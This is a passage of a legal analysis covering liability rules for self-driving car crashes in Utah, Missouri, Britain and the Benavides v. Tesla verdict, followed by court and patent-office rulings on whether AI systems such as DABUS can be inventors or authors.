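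This approach is close to treating the computer as the driver, except that the owner is liable. That makes little difference for a robotaxi company that owns its fleet and writes its software. But a family that bought a self-driving car would be liable for driving mistakes it could neither predict nor correct. Its insurer would usually pay and might then seek repayment from the manufacturer, probably by trying to prove a defect.

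Insurers had a practical interest in the choice between negligence and product liability. A bill summary from the Missouri House of Representatives records testimony that they would otherwise have to base their calculations on product liability law, which requires different proof. The House passed the bill in March 2026 and a Senate committee heard it in April, according to the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Missouri Chamber renews its support for allowing autonomous vehicles on state roads* (2026). *Missouri House Bill HB2069* (2026), from the legislative tracker LegiPlex, shows no Senate passage. The session ended on 15 May, according to the Intermodal Association of North America's *Missouri 2026* (2026), so the bill appears to have died.

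### Utah's easy small claim and difficult large one

The Utah Legislature's *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (SB 292, 2026) took effect on 6 May 2026. It creates a new claim against a car's registered owner, or the company that dispatched it, for anyone directly injured by a Level 4 or 5 car while the system is doing all the driving. The victim has to prove only that the system was engaged and was a proximate cause of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to recognise. She does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The court can reduce her award if she or someone else was partly to blame.

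For the woman with $60,000 in losses, this is better than either of the two lawsuits. But she can recover at most $100,000, including costs and fees, and if she recovers anything this way, she cannot bring another civil claim for the crash. If she needed $900,000 of care, she would have to consider a product claim instead.

The enrolled text, the final version the legislature passed, bars negligence claims against the manufacturers and developers of Level 4 and 5 systems, although KPCW (2026), a local radio station, reported that injured people could also sue for negligence. The text treats allegations of careless design, testing or deployment as product liability claims, which it makes unusually hard to win.

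The plaintiff must prove that a reasonable and feasible alternative design existed. She must also prove that the system, "at scale and in the aggregate", injures more people than humans would when performing a similar task. Even if she proves both, the developer has a complete defence if either it complied with the state of the art when it made the system or the system reduces injuries overall compared with human driving.

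If a fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would, its driving system is not defective under Utah's test, even when one of its cars runs a red light and paralyses a pedestrian. The defence appears to apply even if a sensor left the factory broken, because it extends to manufacturing defects and the definition of a driving system includes hardware. Geistfeld would have required the system to be twice as safe as conventional cars, but Utah requires only that it be no less safe.

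Waymo would start from a strong position in such a case. According to Reason Foundation, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. A plaintiff could challenge the comparison, since crash rates depend heavily on where and when people drive. Koopman and Widen note that the fatality rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. But the plaintiff would have to prove a fact about the entire fleet before she could recover damages for her own injury. That would require experts and data, and Waymo holds much of the data.

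The act also caps compensation for non-economic losses such as pain at $1 million, except in wrongful death cases. In lawsuits over Level 4 and 5 systems, it rules out punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Victims can still bring negligence claims against companies other than the developer, so they could sue a fleet operator that bought its software elsewhere and neglected its sensors. A company that both developed the system and ran the fleet might escape the same claim, because the ban protects developers without clearly distinguishing their work as developers from their other roles.

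The liability provisions expire on 1 July 2030 unless the legislature renews them. KPCW quotes their sponsor, Kirk Cullimore, as wanting to "establish what that liability framework looks like" before more automated vehicles arrive. The small claim is an improvement for people with modest injuries, but those with the worst injuries, the group for whom a product lawsuit used to be practical, have given up much more for it.

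### Britain's insurers pay first

Britain separates compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself, the vehicle's insurer must initially compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was liable, such as the manufacturer or software supplier (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026).

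The woman on the crossing could therefore receive her money without finding out whether a sensor, the software or poor maintenance caused the crash. If anyone investigates the code, it will be an insurer that has many similar claims and can afford experts. The Act has no equivalent of Utah's $100,000 limit.

This scheme does more to help victims than to give manufacturers an incentive to improve their cars' driving. If the insurer pursues every substantial claim against the manufacturer, the company that can correct the bad driving should end up paying for it. But an insurer may decide that a $60,000 claim is not worth a dispute about software, and then car owners will pay through their premiums. Nobody can yet say which will happen, because the scheme applies to vehicles on a government list, and the government had not published one by February 2026.

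### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent verdict about driving software concerns a car with a human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

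Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to watch the road. He was legally the driver, and the plaintiffs brought product liability claims against Tesla. In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled earlier, according to Particle.news' *Judge Upholds $243 Million Verdict Finding Tesla Partly Liable*.

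The human driver's carelessness reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not free it from liability. The jury put the victims' losses at about $130 million, and Tesla's share was a third of that, $43 million. If nobody had been responsible for watching the road, Tesla would have had no driver to share the blame with.

Treating the computer as a driver might have made the case simpler. Koopman's definition of a computer driver covers any computer that has sustained control of the steering, even if a human has to supervise it. A jury could then have asked whether an attentive driver would have gone through that intersection at 62 mph, as well as whether McGee should have been watching. Both the computer and McGee could have been negligent, and the jury would still have had to divide the responsibility.

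Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before trial. Tesla later asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing partly that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages. That limit would cut the award by about $70 million. The plaintiffs dispute Tesla's argument. The appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which also announced a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber objects that the verdict would expand product liability by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard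 in the industry.

Utah's new limits apply only to Level 3 and above, so they would not cover a system like Autopilot. A jury there could still award punitive damages over driver assistance that requires constant supervision, but not over a driverless robotaxi that kills someone.

*Self-Driving Vehicles*, a May 2026 overview by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that some courts have imposed strict liability for driverless cars, but it does not name the cases. It adds that legislatures have not adopted that standard, although Utah's capped claim now does so for smaller losses. Congress had not settled the matter either. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, then before a House committee, would require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases but leave victims to sue under state law.

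## AI systems as inventors

Disputes about AI inventors, unlike those about automated driving, are mostly about who receives a right. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time.

Most of the case law comes from one campaign by Stephen Thaler, an American who built an AI system called DABUS. He applied around the world for patents on two inventions that he said the system had made by itself. He and his lawyers wanted courts to accept that AI systems can invent and that their owners can patent the results.

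### What Thaler filed

DABUS has two neural networks, one that generates ideas and one that evaluates how new they are, according to *Non-Human Inventorship in the UK and Overseas*, an overview by the law firm Ashurst. The first invention is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges. The shape lets containers lock together, improves grip and helps heat pass through the wall. The second is an emergency beacon whose light pulses about four times a second in a pattern meant to attract attention.

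Thaler filed both applications in Britain in the autumn of 2018. He stated that he was not the inventor but did not yet name one. *Patent*, the Artificial Inventor Project's account of its own campaign, explains that the British patent office can assess whether an invention is new and non-obvious before dealing with formalities such as the inventor's name. Both applications passed that preliminary check. In July 2019 Thaler told the office that DABUS was the inventor and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. He also combined the inventions in a single international application, which he pursued in 18 jurisdictions.

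Thaler proposed that DABUS be named as the inventor and that he own the patents. He told the European Patent Office (EPO) that "machines should not own patents" because they have no legal personality, according to the EPO Boards of Appeal's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021). His proposal was therefore much more modest than making AI systems legal persons.

The applications rested on Thaler's claim that DABUS had received only general training in the field, that nobody had built it to solve these particular problems, and that the system itself had recognised its ideas as new. The patent office had no power to investigate this claim, and the British courts never checked it. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court assumed the claim was true and decided only who can be an inventor under British law, so the case did not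 settle whether DABUS had invented anything.

### Does the owner of a machine own its ideas?

DABUS could not sign over any rights, so Thaler needed another way to claim ownership. He relied on accession, a doctrine under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. Thaler's project also gives the examples of fruit from a tree, an object from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a mining computer.

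The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's claim for two reasons. The Patents Act 1977 lists the people who can receive a patent: the inventor, anyone with a better claim when the invention was made (such as an employer), and anyone who takes over the rights of either. The list ends with "and to no other person". Everyone on it has to claim through a human inventor, and on Thaler's own account there was none. The court also held that the doctrine of accession covers tangible property produced by other tangible property. It saw "no principled basis" for applying the doctrine to concepts for new devices.

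The court did not explain at length why it matters that an idea is intangible, but there is a good reason. Only one farmer can keep a calf, so the law has to decide which one, whereas any number of people can use an idea for a container without taking it away from Thaler. His best example is Bitcoin, which is also intangible, but only one person can spend a given coin. A patent creates a monopoly over an idea when there would otherwise be no conflict over who has it, so it needs its own justification.

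Accession would also work badly for most users of AI. Thaler built, trained, used and owned DABUS, so nobody else had a competing claim. But a drug company that uses another firm's model over the internet does not own the model. If owning the software meant owning its output, the developer would own its customers' inventions unless a contract provided otherwise.

### The argument from disclosure

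Thaler's other main argument was based on the purpose of patents. The state offers a temporary monopoly, and in return the inventor publishes how the invention works. According to his project, companies that cannot patent AI-generated inventions may keep them secret, invest less in inventive AI and have less reason to bring products to market. The project points out that most of the cost of a new medicine comes from clinical testing. Even if an AI system makes finding the molecule cheap, a company might still need a patent before it would pay for the trials.

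The project also defended naming DABUS as the inventor on grounds of honesty. It argued that a person who takes credit for an AI system's work does not harm the system, but gains an unfair advantage over real inventors.

A lawmaker could accept the first of these arguments without the second. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), a later decision about the container, quotes the 2021 board as agreeing with Thaler that patents are not limited to human-made inventions. The 2021 board still required an inventor with legal capacity, but added that an applicant could describe the machine's part elsewhere in the application.

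The UK Supreme Court declined to weigh the incentives. It acknowledged that rapid progress in AI might make the policy questions more important, but its task was to interpret the Patents Act 1977. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing had written that Parliament would have to amend the act before machines' inventions could receive patents.

### Why courts refused to name DABUS

In 2021, South Africa granted the first patent naming the AI system DABUS as inventor. Its patent office checks an application's formalities but does not examine whether the invention is new. The project behind DABUS argues that the inventor's name is a formality, so the office did check it. But the law firm Brooks Kushman notes in its survey *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026) that the grant came with no reasoned holding that an AI system can be an inventor. The grant therefore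 carries little weight in other countries.

A week later, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia did give reasons. He held that Australian law allowed an AI inventor and that, at least in this case, the system's owner had the clearest claim to the patent. A larger bench of the same court reversed him in April 2022. It reasoned that every right to a patent under the statute derives from an inventor, and that the "origin of entitlement" lies in "human endeavour". Justice Beach had accepted a machine as the inventor and decided ownership separately, which the appeal judges thought the statute did not allow.

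The US case depended on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that an individual is a human being. The act also requires inventors to swear an oath and refers to them with personal pronouns. The court found no ambiguity in the act and saw no need to consider the nature of invention or the rights of machines, which it called "metaphysical matters". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023.

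British patent law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the Supreme Court concluded from the structure of the act that a deviser must be human. Every British judge who considered the question agreed, but they disagreed about whether Thaler's applications should proceed. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss would have allowed them because Thaler had honestly stated who devised the inventions and why he thought he was entitled to them. Birss did not think it was the patent office's job to decide whether that claim was sound. The Supreme Court held that the office cannot investigate the facts but can reject a statement that is legally impossible on its face.

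Other courts left any change to the legislature. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court ruled in January 2025 that the country's Patent Act covers only inventions made by humans. It accepted that the act's drafters had not anticipated autonomous AI inventions, but thought legislators should debate the social and industrial effects of protecting them. New Zealand's High Court accepted that its statute's wording was broad enough to make Thaler's argument possible. But it found that Parliament had chosen the wording to stop people who merely imported an invention from counting as inventors, and had not meant to include machines.

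India's patent office refused the application on 15 April 2026. According to Intepat's *USPTO AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance vs India’s DABUS Position* (2026), the office held that DABUS lacked the legal status to hold rights, transfer them or make the required declarations. It reportedly also rejected the accession argument. The office found that the claimed invention lacked an inventive step, so the application would have failed even if it had named a human inventor. Thaler appealed to the Delhi High Court, which listed the case for 18 September 2026.

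All these refusals come from a similar gap in the statutes. Patent law has no rule that assigns a machine's invention to an owner, and most of the courts were unwilling to create one. By contrast, when Texas made software the operator of a vehicle, it also wrote a rule that the ticket is issued to somebody else.

### Putting Thaler's name on the form

Having failed with DABUS, Thaler tried to become the inventor himself. The German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024) considered four versions of his paperwork:

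- The first named DABUS. The court refused it because an inventor must be human.
- The second named nobody. The court refused it because an application needs an inventor even if AI found the solution.
- The third named Thaler but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention. The court refused it because the addition cast doubt on whether he was the inventor.
- The fourth named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court accepted it because he was clearly the inventor and DABUS only a means he had used.

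Under German law, a human's contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive on its own. Trivial contributions and work done on someone else's instructions do not count. The Artificial Inventor Project reads the ruling as requiring only that a human caused the invention to be made, which goes a little further than the court did. The judges expressly left open whether owning the system is enough, or whether the person must have trained it, started the search or selected from its results.

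The court was confident that a suitable human could always be found, because it knew of no system that searched for technical solutions without human preparation or influence. Taken literally, the claim about existing systems is hard to dispute, since somebody has to build the system and switch it on. But if the human's part shrinks to typing one sentence, a court will eventually have to decide whether that sentence had a significant influence.

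In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that a person qualifies as an inventor by contributing substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognising the outcome as a patentable invention and applying for a patent (*Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor*, 2025). Merely owning the system is not enough. The court found that Thaler met the test because he had supplied data, trained DABUS and recognised what it produced as an invention. The finding that he recognised the invention fits awkwardly with his earlier statements that DABUS had identified the novelty itself, although he could have agreed with the system afterwards.

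The EPO's board accepted the same general principle in February 2026. Since using AI requires some human input, it should be possible to find and name a person who made a "causal contribution". Thaler still lost, because the board held that his form and an attached statement, read together, did not clearly identify anyone. The form named him as the inventor, but he maintained in the statement that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

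Thaler also tried the wording that the German court had accepted. According to the EPO's *Résumé de Article 081 EPC pour la décision T0528/25 du 05.02.2026*, the board objected that the EPO uses that form when the applicant is not the only inventor, so the added words made it unclear who the inventor was. In January 2026, less than a month before the hearing, he offered a form with only his name on it, but the board refused to admit the new request.

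Something similar had happened in Britain, where Thaler named himself as inventor two days after losing in the Supreme Court. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court judge found the form naming him "obviously defective" because the papers filed with it still identified DABUS as the deviser. He declined to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention.

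### The American test of conception

In the United States, a human inventor must have conceived the invention. Conception means forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan does not count. The idea is complete when a person with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research or experiments.

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published guidance on when a person who uses AI counts as an inventor. It used three factors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. The person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution had to be significant relative to the whole invention, and the person had to do more than explain what was already known.

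The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* withdrew the office's earlier approach of applying the *Pannu* factors to AI-assisted inventions on 28 November 2025. The office reasoned that those factors are for deciding whether several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor, and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. The guidance treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database, even when they generate ideas.

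The underlying court decisions had not changed. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, describe the revision as a change of emphasis under a new administration that wants examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

In principle, though, the new test could be harder for a researcher working alone to meet. Suppose she supplies half of an idea and an AI system supplies the other half. The 2024 test was whether her half was significant, but under the 2025 guidance she must have conceived the complete invention. If a human colleague had supplied the other half, the two could have been joint inventors, but nobody can be the inventor of the AI system's half. The guidance avoids this problem by assuming that a person conceived the whole invention, describing AI as a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention".

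### A molecule proposed by software

Suppose a chemist at a drug company wants a molecule that blocks a protein involved in a disease. She describes the protein to an AI system built by another firm, which proposes 200 molecules. She picks ten that look safe and easy to make. One works in laboratory tests, and her employer applies for a patent on it.

| | Question about the chemist | In her favour | Against her |
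|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Did she conceive the complete molecule? | She could describe its exact structure before anyone made it | She started with a goal, and the software supplied the structure |
| Germany | Did she significantly influence the overall success? | She started the search and chose from the results | The court has not decided whether either is enough |
| Britain | Did she devise the inventive concept? | She used the software as a tool and picked out the useful result | The software proposed the molecule |

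In the United States, a chemist who chooses a molecule from an AI-generated list is its inventor only if reading an idea can count as conceiving it. The USPTO asks whether the inventor knew every feature of the claimed invention so clearly that only ordinary skill was needed to make it. Once the chemist has read the list and chosen a molecule, she arguably meets that test. But conception means forming the idea, and copying a structure from a screen may not count. For new plants, the USPTO's guidance requires the inventor to have helped create the plant as well as noticed that it was unique. A court could similarly require a chemist to have helped create the molecule.

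Her claim would be much stronger if she changed the molecule, for example by replacing a part that made it toxic, and the company patented the changed version. Intepat, an Indian patent firm, similarly suggests that much depends on whether a researcher's checking involved inventive selection or only routine confirmation.

The application would probably get through either way, because the USPTO presumes the people named on it are the real inventors. The serious challenge would come years later, if the drug sold well and a competitor had a reason to attack the patent.

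Her position is strongest in Germany. The Federal Court of Justice's list of contributions that might qualify included both starting a search and selecting from several results, and her contribution would not have to be inventive on its own. But the list also included programming and training the system, so an engineer at the AI developer might claim to be a co-inventor. The drug company would be wise to address this in its contract.

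British courts look for the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. If that concept is the structure of the molecule, and an AI system produced the structure, the chemist may not qualify as the inventor. However, the UK Supreme Court remarked that Thaler's case "might well have been different" if he had claimed to be an inventor using DABUS as a sophisticated tool. The remark did not settle the question, and in 2025 the High Court left open whether selecting an AI system's output is enough to make someone an inventor. In practice, the patent office would accept the chemist's name unless her employer's papers contradicted it.

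All three answers would be less favorable to her if she asked for a single best molecule and sent it straight to an automated laboratory. She would have started the search but chosen only the disease.

### Who has to do what

Patent applicants must name the inventor truthfully. In Britain and Germany, the applicant, usually a company, must state who it believes the inventor is. In the United States, the inventor must also sign an oath or declaration. The AI developer has no part in this unless it is the applicant or one of its staff is an inventor.

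The applicant then needs a chain of title, a series of legal steps connecting it to the inventor. A British employer generally owns what its staff invent in their normal duties, but an American employer needs the chemist to transfer her rights, as Stanford found in its dispute with Roche. The company then holds the patent, and the chemist keeps the right to be named on it, which she can waive.

Letting applicants name an AI system as the inventor would make it easier for them to be truthful in a case like Thaler's. But the chain of title would then begin with a system that cannot own or transfer property, so the legislature would have to choose the first owner. The developer, the deployer and the user could each make a reasonable claim.

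Naming a company would avoid that difficulty, because companies can own and transfer rights. The Artificial Inventor Project reports that Cyprus and Monaco allow corporate inventors. Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), a blog post on the latest EPO decision, notes that the board required a "legally capable person" and did not write "natural person". If the board chose those words deliberately, they might leave some room for non-human inventors, though this seems optimistic because the EPO's rules also ask for the inventor's family name and given names.

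According to the project, Israel and Austria do not require patent applications to name an inventor, but Israel still refused Thaler's application. Omitting the inventor's name does not establish who is entitled to the patent.

A company that applies for patents in several countries cannot simply follow each country's preference on who to name as inventor. Applicants usually rely on the date of their first filing, called the priority date, so that anything published afterwards does not count against them. The USPTO will not accept a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI system as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names both a human and an AI system, the US application must list only the human. A company that names its AI system as sole inventor in South Africa could therefore lose its priority date in the United States, and perhaps the patent.

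### Does the rule reward concealment?

Thaler argued that refusing AI inventors forces applicants to hide the machine's role and name a person instead. The British proceedings provide good evidence that this would work. At the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked whether the patent office would have objected if Thaler had simply named himself. The office's lawyer said it would have done nothing, because it does not investigate whether the named person is the real inventor or even exists.

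In 2025 the High Court judge agreed that an applicant who named himself as inventor and did not mention the AI system would have met no objection. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* explains that the EPO does not check whether the named inventor is the real one either, and the German court noted that the German patent office is generally not responsible for checking. Two applicants with the same invention can therefore get different results because only one disclosed the AI system's role.

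That shows applicants have an incentive to conceal an AI system's part in an invention, but not how many do. Thaler disclosed everything because he wanted a test case. If an applicant successfully concealed the system's part, there would be no refusal to count.

Misrepresenting the inventor can be a crime in the United States and Canada, and a false name can put a patent at risk if a competitor challenges it. But much of the routine enforcement depends on complaints from people who were left out. A chemist whose manager takes credit for her molecule can go to the patent office or a court and demand to be named. An AI system will not complain, which leaves competitors, who have little reason to investigate a patent unless it blocks something they want to do.

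A company can also reveal very little without lying. The law firm Brooks Kushman reports that some applicants may prefer to rely on ordinary invention records and avoid creating "unnecessary AI-use narratives". The firm warns that this can leave lawyers with little evidence if someone later questions who the inventor was. It recommends recording which people selected, modified and tested the AI system's output.

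Applicants have more reason to exaggerate the human's contribution when the law requires a larger one. The chemist's employer could probably describe her work accurately and still get its patent in Germany, but in the United States it would have more reason to present her choice from a list as conception.

The prediction that companies will keep AI-generated inventions secret is weaker. A competitor can buy and examine Thaler's container, and can analyse a drug once it is on sale. Secrecy is more useful for something like a manufacturing process, but that is also true when a human invents it. And a company that can easily name an employee as the inventor has little need for secrecy. The two predictions are therefore in tension, because the easier it is to hide the AI system's part, the fewer inventions the rule will keep out of the patent system.

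The High Court judge suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions. By itself, this could encourage concealment, because applicants who answered honestly might lose the patent. The requirement would work better alongside a clear rule on what the human must have done. The German court came close to this when it treated Thaler's statement about prompting DABUS as legally irrelevant, which let him mention the system and still be named as the inventor.

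## AI systems as authors

Thaler also sought copyright in a picture generated by another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine. Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work, such as the right to copy and distribute it. Unlike a patent, it protects the particular words or image but not the ideas behind them, and it exists from the moment someone creates the work. In the United States, though, authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for copying, so the Copyright Office has to decide which works have an author.

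### Thaler's picture

In 2019 Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked for reconsideration, each time agreeing that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but arguing that the law should not require it.

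A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges examined what the rest of the act takes for granted about authors. Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, wrote for the court that many of its provisions make sense only if the author is human:

- The author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
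- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the right to end earlier transfers of the copyright.
- An owner who transfers a copyright has to sign a document.

The act also refers to authors' nationality and intentions, and it consistently treats machines as tools.

The arguments about lifespan and children are weaker than the one about ownership. Companies have neither, yet they can hold an author's rights, and the act gives them a fixed term of 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. Congress could do the same for a machine's picture. Ownership is a more serious problem because a right needs somebody to hold it, and the lack of a holder also defeated the DABUS patent applications. But the court admitted that even this rule has exceptions. In the nineteenth century,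 married American women wrote books that qualified for copyright when the law barred them from owning it. The court therefore relied on the provisions taken together, and on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973, and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the act three years later.

Thaler replied that the act already accepts authors who are not human. If an employee creates a work as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author". Thaler argued that this deeming provision covered him because the Creativity Machine was his employee. The court read "considered" narrowly, holding that the clause transfers authorship of a human's work to the employer and so doesn't apply if no human created the work. The lower court had made the same point about property, reasoning that the machine never had a copyright to pass on.

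The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The denial leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the justices agreed with it.

### How much a prompt counts

Most people who use AI want to be named as the author themselves, and the ruling says little about them. Late in the case, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court would not consider this because he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. The opinion remarks only that a human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". The developer, deployer and user may be three different people, and the court did not need to choose between them. The human-author rule will probably have little practical effect, according to Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, since applicants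 can nominally put one of these people on the form.

In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes it, and that existing tools did not give users enough control over the result to count as its authors. The Office does accept that a person who arranges AI-generated pictures creatively, or changes them enough, has copyright in the arrangement or the changes. In 2023, for example, it refused to protect the AI-generated images in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but recognized the author's rights in the text and the layout.

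Jason Allen is challenging this approach in a Colorado federal court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. To make it, he typed more than 600 prompts into the image generator Midjourney, chose a result, altered it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that he could probably have registered the picture if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated. The registration would have covered his own alterations, but Allen refused and claimed the whole image.

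Allen argues that the Copyright Office applies a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture. The comparison is fair up to a point. Photographers don't control every detail, but they normally decide where to stand and when to press the shutter, and those decisions are visible in the photograph. Allen described what he wanted, and Midjourney determined the shapes, the lighting and the position of the figures. The number of prompts mainly shows how hard he worked, which US copyright law does not reward. His case would be stronger if he showed that particular prompts had determined particular details. The Office's view also depends on the technology of the time. In its January 2025 report, it gave a more favourable example of a tool that lets the user select and place individual elements.

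Both sides finished their written arguments in early 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided in July. Even a win might not make Allen the author of the whole picture. He is challenging an agency's decision, so the court could simply order the Office to reconsider his application with more attention to what he did.

A newer case may be harder for the Office. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset and told an AI tool to render the photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and he sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that it is unclear what Sahni should disclaim, since both the photograph and the choice of style were his. Under the Office's reasoning, he presumably owns whatever is still visible of his photograph but not the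 brushwork. Canada's copyright office had registered the same picture in 2021 with the software as Sahni's co-author, but it does not examine claims of authorship. South Africa's patent office likewise checked little before granting the DABUS patent.

The American system also relies heavily on what applicants disclose. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told a Senate subcommittee that it had registered more than 7,000 works whose applicants disclaimed AI-generated material (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026). The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so fewer than one in 200 has led to such a registration since it issued its guidance in March 2023. Most applicants may use too little AI to require a disclaimer. But some have probably failed to disclose AI-generated material, as some patent applicants may do, and the Office cannot easily tell them from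 applicants who used no AI.

### Britain names the person who made the arrangements

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated writing, music and art that has no human author. It deems the author to be the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. Protection lasts 50 years from creation. The minister responsible called the act "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and hoped it would encourage people to invest in AI systems.

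The section accepts that a machine did the work and gives the copyright to a human, as Thaler wanted British courts to do with patents. It does not require anyone to claim that the human was creative. Thaler built and ran the Creativity Machine, so in Britain he would have had a reasonable claim to copyright in the picture he could not register in America. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government considers that when a work is made with a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be the person who typed the prompt. That seems right for most chatbots, though a developer could argue that building the model was the more important arrangement.

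A later change in the law has made the section hard to apply. It covers only original works, and courts now define an original work as its author's "own intellectual creation", one that reflects the author's personality and creative choices. A work with no human author can hardly meet that test. The government doubts that a court would treat the section as meaningless, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. But no court has explained how a work with no human author can be original.

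In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the section unless new evidence shows that it is useful. Its consultation had found very little evidence that anyone relied on the section, and 78% of respondents to this part of the online survey opposed keeping it. Many of them worked in the creative industries and did not want to compete with protected machine output. The AI companies did not defend the section strongly either. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it because it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs". The section's original purpose has also weakened. In 1988 getting a computer to produce anything worth protecting was expensive, but an image generator can now produce thousands of pictures for very little money, so it is hard to see why more encouragement is needed.

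The proposal is not yet law, and it would leave a large exception. Britain separately gives the producers of sound recordings and films rights in them, even if no human creativity was involved, so a recording of birdsong qualifies. If an AI system generates a song, the song's producer could lose any copyright in the tune and words but would still have rights in the recording. The change would mostly affect text and still images.

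### Chinese courts ask for evidence of choices

China has no rule like section 9(3), and its courts apply ordinary copyright law to people who write prompts. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun* (2023), Li had used an AI image generator to make a picture of a young woman and shared it online, and Liu reused it without permission. The Beijing Internet Court decided that Li was the author because he had determined details of the image through his prompts and adjusted the prompts and settings until he was satisfied. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. In another case that the UK government describes, two businesses had to compensate a man who had generated an image and then edited it with other software.

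Chinese courts have also rejected copyright claims by people who wrote prompts. A court in Zhangjiagang ruled against a designer who had used Midjourney to generate pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. It found that her prompts did not show enough individual choice, and she could not reproduce the images or provide records of how she had refined them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had sided with Li, rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant because the claimant had kept no record of making it and could offer only a later reconstruction.

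These rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. The Chinese courts seem willing to accept that prompts can amount to authorship, but they expect the person to prove it. The US Copyright Office starts from the opposite assumption, that a prompt gives the software an idea and the software supplies the expression. Li would probably have failed in Washington, and Allen might have done well in Beijing if he had kept his 600 prompts. The Chinese approach favours people who save their drafts, which is easy for professionals, but few casual users think to do it. It also leaves authorship open to dispute for every picture, and damages of 500 yuan would cover little of a lawyer's time.

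### Responsibility for infringing output

Legal authorship gives an author almost nothing but rights. The burdens people associate with it, such as answering for plagiarism or libel, mostly come from other rules, which apply to anyone who copies a protected work or publishes a false statement. A picture with no author in law can therefore still infringe somebody else's copyright. This is the main difference from driving, where the police can have nobody to ticket if a car has no driver in law.

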